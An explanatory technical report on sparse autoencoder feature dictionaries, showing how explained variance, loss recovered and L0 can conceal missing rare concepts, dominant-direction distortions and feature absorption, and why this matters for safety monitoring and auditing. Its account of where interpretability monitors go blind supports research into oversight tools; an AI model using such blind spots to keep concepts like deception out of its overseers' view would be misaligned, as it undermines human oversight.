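# What aggregate coverage statistics conceal about interpretability dictionaries

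## What a feature dictionary is and how it is summarised

An interpretability dictionary is a long list of directions in the space of a neural network's internal states. Researchers learn the list from data, usually with a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so that a sum of a few entries approximates any state the network passes through. They hope that each entry corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text, a legal citation or a request for help with a crime. The method spread quickly after 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone, and Google has published dictionaries for every layer of several of its open models. People who use these dictionaries for safety work need to know whether they can rely on a particular one, but most of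 the published information about its quality consists of averages.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE studies use, an activation has 2,304 entries and can be pictured as an arrow in a 2,304-dimensional space.

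Reading an activation entry by entry mostly fails, because each entry (or "neuron") usually stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here means a direction in activation space that the network uses. A token's activation is then the sum of the directions of all the features present on it, each scaled by the feature's strength. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature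 can look like weak activity in other features. This interference is small when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs, because they are then seldom active together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in tiny networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. There is also some evidence that not every feature is a single direction. Days of the week and months of the year, for instance, seem to lie on circles inside several language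 models, although researchers dispute what the circles mean.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, one can try to work backwards from many activations to the directions. An SAE attempts this in two steps. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes one number per latent, where a latent is one entry of the dictionary. In the basic design the number is a weighted sum of the entries of x, plus a constant, with any negative result set to zero (an operation called ReLU). These numbers z₁, z₂ and so on are the latents' strengths on that input, and a latent is active when its strength is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each latent has a decoder direction d, a vector that it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength:

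x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a fixed offset and m is the number of latents, which is usually far larger than the number of entries in x. A common choice is 32 times as many. For Gemma 2 2B, this gives 73,728 latents, of which perhaps a hundred are active on a given token.

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder directions and the offsets so as to make the following quantity small on average, over hundreds of millions or billions of tokens:

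‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises latent activity, and the coefficient λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the K strongest latents on each input, and a JumpReLU SAE sets each latent to zero when it falls below that latent's learned threshold. Training uses no labels, so nothing in the data marks a request as harmful.

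An example with two dimensions and three latents shows the mechanism. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) places three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Suppose training has gone perfectly, so the decoder directions match the features, with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder measure the activation's projection onto each direction, with all offsets at zero.

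If only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder measures 2 along the first direction and −1 along each of the others, ReLU sets the two negatives to zero, and the decoder returns 2d₁, which equals the activation. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without error if only one is present at a time. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the measurements are 1, 1 and −2. The right two latents are active, but at half their proper strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), and no method could distinguish this input from one with no features.

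In the toy case the decoder directions match the features by assumption, but in a real network the match is not guaranteed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the premise that training for good reconstruction and sparsity together should yield directions that line up with the model's own features. The training objective does not measure that alignment. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a dictionary of unlimited size that has a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, but a person reading it would learn nothing about the model.

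### Feature, latent and concept

A feature belongs to the network. Researchers know the features for certain only in synthetic data, where they put the features in themselves, and the definition of a feature is still unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions. "Any function of the input" seemed too broad, and "any property that humans understand" would exclude properties that a model has discovered and humans have not. They tentatively chose properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

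A latent is part of the dictionary and has a strength on each input and a decoder direction. Whether it corresponds to any feature is an open question for each latent. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) adopted the word for this reason in *Gemma Scope*, the paper that accompanied Google's first large release of dictionaries, and noted that earlier work had used "feature" for both latents and features. They still write of "more than 30 million learned features" in the introduction, adding that many of them probably overlap. Bricken and colleagues also write "feature" where this report writes "latent".

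A concept is a property that an input has or lacks and that a person can put into words, such as "this is a harmful request". A safety team starts from concepts, but a given concept may not have one feature in the network or one latent in the dictionary. The network may spread it over several directions, or the dictionary may split it among several latents. A general latent may also fail to fire on some cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead, which researchers call absorption. For this reason Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent from the model.

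### Scoring a detector

The standard way to test whether activations contain information about a concept is a linear probe. Someone labels a set of inputs as having the concept or lacking it, records the activations, and fits a weight to each entry so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. A dense probe may use every dimension of the activation, while a sparse probe may use only a few latents, often just one. Karvonen and colleagues pick the latents whose average strength differs most between the two groups and fit the probe on those alone, which tests whether the dictionary has concentrated the concept in a few latents. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input are readable even from networks with random weights, so a successful probe shows that the concept is readable from the activations but not that the model uses it.

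Probes and latents can both serve as detectors, and the same scores apply to both. Suppose a latent seems to detect harmful requests, and a tester runs it on 1,000 labelled requests, 50 of them harmful.

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of true cases that the latent catches, here 30 of 50, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a detector that is excellent on one measure and poor on the other cannot have a high F1. Accuracy would be misleading here because the latent is right on 970 of the 1,000 requests, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 950. F1 does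 not show which of precision and recall is higher. It would be the same if precision were 60% and recall 75%, though someone who fears missed cases more than false alarms would much prefer that.

### What the summaries average over

Computing these scores requires a named concept and labelled examples. Published summaries of a dictionary mostly use neither, and they fall into three groups. Reconstruction summaries describe how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, either as the share of variance reproduced (explained variance) or as the share of the model's predictive performance kept when the reconstructions replace the real activations (loss recovered). Sparsity summaries describe how many latents are active at once, usually as L0, the average number per input. Similarity summaries compare one dictionary's decoder directions with another's, perhaps from a second training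 run, by finding the closest match for each direction and plotting the similarities as a histogram.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is fairly representative of current practice. For its dictionaries of the Gemma 3 models, it reports the rise in prediction error when reconstructions replace the model's activations, the unexplained variance, L0, how often each latent is active, and a score for how well a language model can describe the latents in words. The reconstruction and sparsity figures were computed on 2,048 text sequences of 1,024 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens. The paper also repeats a caution from the 2024 release that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of quality. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single satisfactory number in 2023 and did not find one.

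One problem is that each of these figures is an average or a distribution over something large, while a safety question is usually about one concept. Suppose we delete the third latent from the toy dictionary. Feature 3 is present, alone, on one token in a thousand, and each of the other tokens has either feature 1 or feature 2. The dictionary still reconstructs 999 of 1,000 activations exactly. On the remaining token, both encoder measurements are negative, so neither latent is active and the reconstruction is zero. The average over tokens looks nearly perfect, even though recall is zero for whatever concept corresponds to feature 3.

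Averaging over variance similarly hides the loss of a weak but important feature, because the feature contributes little to the total however much the model's behaviour depends on it. Averaging over latents hides the loss of a concept among tens of thousands of other entries. In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 73,728 latents, one missing latent would not visibly change any histogram.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how many features an SAE can miss while still reconstructing activations well. They generated synthetic activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some present on about one input in 16 and others on fewer than one in 300,000, and trained SAEs with as many latents as features and the correct sparsity. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the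 recovered features were among the most frequent. These percentages do not transfer to a language model, whose features are surely not independent random directions as they were here, but the result shows that good reconstruction does not prove that an SAE has found the features.

The summaries are still useful, because a dictionary that reconstructs activations badly is a poor candidate for almost any purpose. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient". A good average would be fair evidence about a single concept if that concept were typical of the data, but there is little reason to expect this of harmful requests, deception and sabotage, which are rare in ordinary text.

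### What people want a dictionary for

How much a missing concept matters depends on what the dictionary is used for. In monitoring, someone watches the latents for a known concept while the model runs and raises an alarm when it appears. Missed cases are the main danger, so recall on that concept matters more than any of the summary statistics. A probe trained on the activations can do the same job. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) observes that a reconstruction cannot contain more information about an input than the activation it came from, so the probe starts with an advantage.

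Another use is editing the model's behaviour by raising or lowering a latent's strength during the computation, for example to make the model refuse more reliably or to suppress dangerous knowledge. The latent must affect the intended behaviour and leave other behaviour unchanged, which detection scores do not test.

The third is auditing for problems that nobody has named in advance. An auditor looks through the latents that are active when a model behaves oddly and asks what they have in common. Anthropic experimented with SAE latents in this way, alongside other interpretability methods, during the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Peng and colleagues think dictionaries work best here, because the search can turn up a concept that a probe would need from the start. Gaps in the dictionary are also hardest to notice here. A monitoring team can test its latent on labelled examples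 and count the misses, but an auditor whose dictionary has no latent for the problem sees nothing unusual and has no list of concepts to check against.

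## What explained variance and loss recovered leave out

Developers of dictionaries usually report reconstruction quality first, as explained variance or loss recovered. Both are averages over tokens, so a rare concept has little effect on them. In some models, a single direction that has little to do with the content of the text accounts for almost all the variance, so explained variance reveals little even about common concepts.

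### Explained variance

*Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a change to the way SAEs learn, uses the standard definition. For a sample of activations x with reconstructions x̂ and mean activation μ,

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the dictionary's squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from guessing the mean activation every time. An explained variance of 80% is therefore the same result as an FVU of 0.20. Both errors are summed over the activation's dimensions and averaged over tokens, so directions in which activations vary a lot count for more than directions in which they vary little.

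Definitions differ in detail, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error instead of its mean square, which ignores any constant offset between activation and reconstruction. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) rescale every activation to length one before measuring anything, so tokens with very large activations cannot dominate.

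A dictionary can score high on explained variance and still miss important information, because the concept that carries it may contribute almost nothing to the variance. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) nevertheless takes its explained variance of 0.9978 to indicate that the latents preserve "most of the information" in the activations.

Suppose that 20 features are active on each token, all equally strong and at right angles to one another, and that no single feature is common. Each active feature then supplies about a twentieth of the variance on its token. One of the features corresponds to a concept that occurs on 1 token in 100,000. If the dictionary has no latent for it, the reconstruction loses a twentieth of the variance on that token and nothing anywhere else:

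1/20 × 1/100,000 = 0.0000005

Suppose a dictionary misses a concept that appears on one token in 100,000 and accounts for about 5% of the variance on those tokens. The dictionary loses about 5 in 10 million of the total variance, so a score of 80% would fall to 79.99995%. Missing a thousand such concepts would lower the score by only 0.05 percentage points. Missing a feature half as strong would lower the score by a quarter as much, because variance grows with the square of strength. In a sample of 2.1 million tokens, the size McDougall and colleagues used for Gemma Scope 2, the concept would appear about 21 times. If a tester measured explained variance only on the tokens that have the concept, the score would fall by about five percentage points, which is large enough to notice.

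The same arithmetic applies during training, because training also reduces squared error. Using a latent for a rare concept lowers that error very little, which fits the finding from synthetic data that SAEs mostly recover frequent features.

### Loss recovered

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p over tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. To compute loss recovered, a tester runs the model on the same text three times: once unchanged, once with the reconstructions in place of one layer's activations (often called splicing), and once with those activations set to zero. Karvonen and colleagues write the score as

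loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the original loss, H* the spliced loss and H₀ the loss with zeroed activations. With an original loss of 3.0, a spliced loss of 3.2 and a zeroed loss of 12, the score is (3.2 − 12) / (3.0 − 12) = 8.8/9, or 97.8%.

This score looks excellent mainly because the baseline is so bad. A loss of 12 is what a model would get by guessing at random among about 160,000 tokens, so the score compares the dictionary with a model that no longer works. The rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.2 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 18%. The same dictionary would score 90% if the baseline came from gentler damage that raised the loss only to 5, and 80% if the baseline loss were 4.

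Gao and colleagues make this objection and offer another measure. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% when they spliced it into GPT-4, but a language model trained from scratch could match the spliced model's loss with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) also indicates how compressed the top of the scale is. It splits each activation into two components, and discarding one of them, with no SAE involved, gives a score of 92–95%, compared with 97–99% for SAEs trained on the whole activations.

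Loss recovered improves on explained variance by weighting errors by their effect on the model's predictions, so a weak feature that matters a lot to the next token still counts. But rare concepts still have little effect on the score. Suppose that losing the concept above raises the loss by 5 on the one token in 100,000 where it occurs. The average loss rises by 0.00005, and the score in the example falls by about 0.0006 percentage points. Even if the damage extended over a hundred tokens each time, the score would fall by only about 0.06 points. Losing a concept that matters only in situations missing from the test text, such as a conversation with someone planning a crime, would not change the score.

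Two dictionaries can also have nearly the same loss recovered but very different latents, so a high score does not show which latents a dictionary has. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for three language models on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and compared the smaller runs with the largest. Loss recovered was only modestly lower at 5 million tokens, and at 25 and 50 million it was generally very close to the 500-million-token result. They then matched latents one to one, requiring both encoder and decoder directions to agree closely. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a match at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Latents without a match may still be useful, because the largest run is not a list of the true features, and single latents from the smaller runs detected labelled concepts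 about as well as those from the largest.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

In many language models, features differ greatly in strength, although the arithmetic so far assumed they were equally strong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines how this affects the usual scores. Massive activations are unusually large values that a model's early layers write in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. The model uses them to create attention sinks, which are tokens that draw attention from other tokens largely regardless of the text's content.

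Because these values are so large, most of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1), which is by definition the direction in which activations vary most. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If w is PC1's share, the FVU splits exactly into two parts:

FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

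SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so PC1 adds almost nothing to the reported FVU. The reported FVU is therefore roughly (1 − w) times the FVU outside PC1, where w is PC1's share of the variance. For the SAEs of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 1 − w is 0.0011 and the FVU outside PC1 is 0.33. This gives a reported FVU of 0.00037, or 99.96% of variance explained, which is about 890 times smaller than the FVU outside PC1.

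| Model | Variance along PC1 | Explained variance, as usually reported | Variance outside PC1 left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance", and their probes support the name. They trained linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B's activations for four text classification tasks, covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. Average accuracy was 86.2% with the full activations, 86.3% with PC1 removed, and 38.7% with PC1 alone, which is little better than guessing. PC1 held 99.9% of the variance, so the remaining 0.1% was enough for these concepts. PC1 does matter to the model's predictions, since replacing it with its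 average value raised Qwen's loss from 2.6 to 8.4, but it has little to do with the concepts that people want a dictionary to find. With a PC1 this dominant, missing the rare concept in the earlier example would lower explained variance by about 6 in 10 billion instead of 5 in 10 million.

### The most important latents recur least

Massive activations also distort the choice of which latents to study. A common measure of a latent's importance is how much the model's loss rises when the latent is set to zero in the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs trained from different random starts, counting a latent as recurring if some decoder direction in the other run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Four other models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, gave similar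 results. One would expect important latents to recur, because the model and the data should determine them.

This happens because an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose PC1 points along (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) can rebuild it at strength 10. So can two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each at strength 10, because their vertical parts cancel. There are infinitely many such pairs. A TopK SAE limits how many latents are active but not how strong they are, so nothing in its training favours the single latent over a pair, and which set it learns depends on the random initialization.

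Deleting one latent of the pair leaves (5, 8.7) or (5, −8.7), which points 60 degrees away from the original activation. The model's predictions get much worse, so the deleted latent looks very important, although neither latent has to correspond to anything in the text. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lies outside PC1, which breaks the cancellation but leaves PC1 intact. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage from deleting the whole latent.

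They also tested the explanation by changing the training objective. The single latent needs a total strength of 10 and the pair needs 20, so a penalty on total strength should favour the single latent. When they added a small penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because recurrence rose as predicted with little other change. Older SAEs, which use ReLU and a strength penalty, had recurrence rates of 95–100% in every model tested.

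The failure is confined to the top of the ranking. Across all latents, important ones were slightly more likely to recur, and the latents that jointly rebuild PC1 made up only about 1% of each dictionary. The result also depends on how importance is measured. When latents in GPT-2 were set to another of their typical nonzero values instead of zero, 83% of the resulting top 50 recurred, but in Pythia-1.4B the same change raised the figure only to 27.5%. Still, researchers often choose which latents to examine from the top of a deletion-based ranking, and in the affected models most of those latents are specific to one training run.

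### The correction and its limits

The proposed correction computes PC1 from the training activations, subtracts each activation's PC1 component, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the component back before the reconstruction goes into the model. In the models where important latents had recurred less often than average, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside PC1 also improved, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the others, partly because an ordinary SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents on tokens with massive activations for directions partly aligned with PC1.

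People using someone else's dictionary can get much of the benefit without retraining by dropping from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excluded between 0.7% and 4% of latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred.

Neither version improves concept detection much. Even after retraining, the SAEs left 11–28% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. For probes on 20 latents, the average differences in accuracy between the corrected and ordinary dictionaries were less than one percentage point. The correction makes the score less misleading and the ranking more stable, but a concept missing from the ordinary dictionary may well be missing from the corrected one too.

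The problem is small to begin with in several settings. In the two Gemma 2 models, the 50 most important latents recurred in 87% and 92% of cases, compared with a dictionary average of 58%. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents recurred without correction. Leaving out the first token of each text lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

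The effect of PC1 on the reported score also varies among released dictionaries. Delisle and Tan measured it by dividing the FVU outside PC1 by the total FVU, so a ratio near 1 means that excluding PC1 barely changes the score. The median was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, which exclude special tokens or normalise the activations, though the ratio reached 1.56 in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The median was 2.1 for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries they tested, all for Gemma 3 1B. One of these left 17% of the total variance unexplained but 36% of the variance outside PC1. Alibaba's Qwen Scope had a median of 98.8 on all tokens. At early and middle layers, the ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations, which Qwen Scope's developers had also filtered out in training.

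The 33% for Qwen-2.5-7B comes from fairly small SAEs trained on 5 million tokens, and a larger dictionary would probably leave less unexplained. But the ratio depends almost entirely on PC1's share of the variance, so anyone with the activations can estimate how much a reported score hides before looking at the dictionary. The aircraft study's 0.9978 would need this check too, since its activations were not normalised. In DINOv2, a widely used vision model, Delisle and Tan found an FVU of 0.013 overall and 0.34 outside PC1.

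### What is in the unexplained remainder

Researchers often call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct its "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) show in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of it has structure, whereas a high FVU would be no cause for concern if it were random noise. For 329 released SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they recorded the reconstruction error on about 247,000 activations and tried to predict it from the original activations with a linear map.

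If an SAE lacks a latent for some feature, the feature's whole contribution ends up in the error, and a linear map can largely predict it from the activation. Such maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vectors, typically around half. The size of the error was more predictable, and linear probes explained 70–95% of its variance. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors are concentrated on particular inputs, which an average conceals.

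Engels and colleagues then compared the linearly predictable part of the error with the rest, which they call nonlinear error. For one SAE of Gemma 2 9B, the two parts were about equally large. They trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of that part's variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. The latents learned from the linear part were also somewhat easier to describe in words. They conclude that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that remain to be learned. The difference of five percentage points is fairly modest support for this, although other tests also supported it. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

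A missing concept could therefore easily sit in the linear part of the error, where a probe on the original activations could find it but a probe on the reconstructions could not. Longer training may not add it to the dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses SAEs with a strength penalty and derives conditions under which a feature can stably remain in the error. This can happen if the feature varies widely while the existing latents are inactive, because no small adjustment to a latent then improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the extra penalty.

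Adding latents reduces only part of the error. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, wider SAEs of the same sparsity had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about constant. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that their curves of error against dictionary size fitted much better with a constant term, representing error that would remain at any size. They suggested that unstructured noise in the activations might be responsible. Such a constant is extrapolated from the sizes tested, and Shi and colleagues note that its origin is unresolved. They also warn that publications use "dark matter" for several quantities, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

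A smaller remainder does not always mean a better dictionary. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation would leave no remainder, but Gao and colleagues, who imagine one in a 2024 footnote, call it "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Real dictionaries are far from this limit, but Karvonen and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000. Loss recovered generally rose, while most designs became worse at keeping a general concept in its own latent.

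## How the reward for sparsity makes latents miss cases

A dictionary can contain a latent for a concept that fails to activate in many cases where the concept is present. This often results from the sparsity term in the training objective, which favours codes with few active latents. The usual sparsity statistics do not reveal the problem, and the most common one, L0, can even improve because of it.

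### What L0 and firing frequencies can diagnose

The developer of a TopK SAE sets L0 (the average number of latents active on an input) directly, while in most other designs it depends on the penalty coefficient λ. A latent's firing frequency is the share of inputs on which it is active, and L0 is the sum of these frequencies across all latents. In a dictionary with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40, the average latent therefore fires on about one token in 800.

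Developers often plot the latents' activation frequencies as a histogram on a logarithmic scale. Dead latents, which are never active over a long stretch of data, sit at the left edge. If a quarter of the latents are dead, the dictionary is effectively a quarter smaller than its stated size. Latents at the right edge are active on a large share of tokens and are unlikely to stand for anything specific. L0 indicates how many latents a person must read to account for one activation.

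These statistics are good for finding failed training runs and wasted latents, but they cannot show whether a latent that is active on 1% of tokens is active on the right ones.

### A concept and its special case

Suppose concept A occurs on 10% of inputs, and B, a special case of A, on 2%. A could be "harmful request" and B "request for help making a poison", although real frequencies would be far lower. The network has one feature for each, with directions **a** and **b** of length one, at right angles. Two dictionaries with two latents each can rebuild these activations perfectly:

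| Input | Share of inputs | Activation | Active in the faithful code | Active in the absorbing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 0 | none | none |
| A but not B | 8% | **a** | latent A | latent A |
| B, and therefore A | 2% | **a** + **b** | latents A and B | latent B |
| L0 | | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

In the faithful code, the decoder directions are **a** and **b**. In the absorbing code, latent B has the decoder direction **a** + **b**, so it can reconstruct the activation **a** + **b** alone. Latent A's encoder takes the dot product of the activation with **a** − **b**, which is 1 when the activation is **a** and 1 − 1 = 0 when it is **a** + **b**. Both codes have 100% explained variance and 100% loss recovered, and the absorbing code has the lower L0.

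In the absorbing code, latent A detects A with 100% precision but only 80% recall. Its decoder direction still matches **a** exactly, so comparing directions would not reveal the missed cases. Its firing frequency falls from 10% to 8%, which is barely visible on a logarithmic histogram. Anyone who reads the inputs that activate it most will find only correct examples.

Latent A misses every harmful request about poison and catches all the others, so its recall would be 100% on a test set without poison requests.

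Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure and proved that the training objective favours it. They considered a family of codes between the two extremes, in which the encoder of latent A measures **a** − δ**b** and the decoder direction of latent B is **b** + δ**a**, with δ between 0 and 1. Every code in the family reconstructs perfectly. The average total strength of the latents, which a standard SAE penalises, is

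P(A without B) + (2 − δ) × P(B) = 0.08 + 0.02 × (2 − δ) = 0.12 − 0.02δ

The penalty therefore falls steadily as δ rises from 0 (faithful) to 1 (absorbing). Many SAEs require decoder directions to have length one. Latent B then needs a strength of √2 instead of 1, which shrinks the total reduction from 0.02 to about 0.012, but absorbing still gives the lower penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reaches a compatible result for an idealised dictionary with a strength penalty: at an optimum, no latent turns on only while another is active. The faithful code doesn't meet this condition, since latent B is active only when latent A is.

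In a TopK design, using one latent instead of two on B lets another latent be active, which can improve the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in a toy model with BatchTopK, a variant that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs.

They also found milder forms of this problem. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent was sometimes only weakly active on the special case, at 0.22 instead of 1.00 in one example. When the special case occurred without the general feature 5% of the time, the general latent's activation fell to 0.67 on cases where both were present. A monitor with a high alarm threshold could miss these cases too.

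### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept with indisputable labels, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words followed by their first letters, then a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained linear probes on 80% of the words and used them as the standard of comparison on the rest. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

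No Gemma Scope dictionary matched the probes' average F1. Dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have the opposite.

A layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 had a latent for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for starting with S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly on that word, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the part of its direction along the probe was removed, deleting it no longer had a significant effect.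 So the model was still using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the main latent for that concept was inactive.

Their absorption rate counts such cases automatically, in four steps:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. A further latent counts as a main one if adding it to a sparse probe raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive.
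3. On each of these words, estimate how much deleting each active latent would reduce the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has by far the largest effect and its direction has some similarity to the probe's.
4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of the letter's words that the probe identifies.

Every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption. The rate rose with more latents and with lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report an average rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

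The original measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token, so deleting latents at the word has little effect. But spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, since every word is a special case of "starts with this letter" and common words often have their own latents. The rate for a concept such as deception could be quite different.

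A general latent can lose cases to latents that are not strictly narrower than it. The later paper *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined absorption in 36 dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, using about 169,000 tokens. Almost none of the absorbing latents covered a subset of the general latent's tokens, and about half of the tokens they covered did not start with the general latent's letter. In one TopK dictionary, the main S latent missed 682 tokens, and a latent for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of them. That latent was also active on "estanding".

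The misses were also often spread across many absorbing latents. Each typically accounted for about 1% of a general latent's misses, and together they accounted for 50–71%. Adding one or two obvious special cases to a monitor would therefore recover only some of the lost recall. In TopK dictionaries, the general latent usually had a positive score on the missed tokens, but other latents scored higher. Reading the scores before the TopK cut might recover some of these cases, at the risk of more false alarms.

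### Splitting and composition

With more special cases, the general latent can miss most of the inputs where its concept occurs. Suppose A occurs on 10% of inputs and has four special cases that never overlap, each on 2% of inputs. If all four have absorbing latents, latent A fires only on the remaining 2%, so its recall is 20%. If a fifth special case covers that 2%, no general latent is needed. Researchers call this complete division into narrower latents feature splitting. It can be harmless when the parts are few and recognisable. One Gemma Scope dictionary had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, and a tester could use both.

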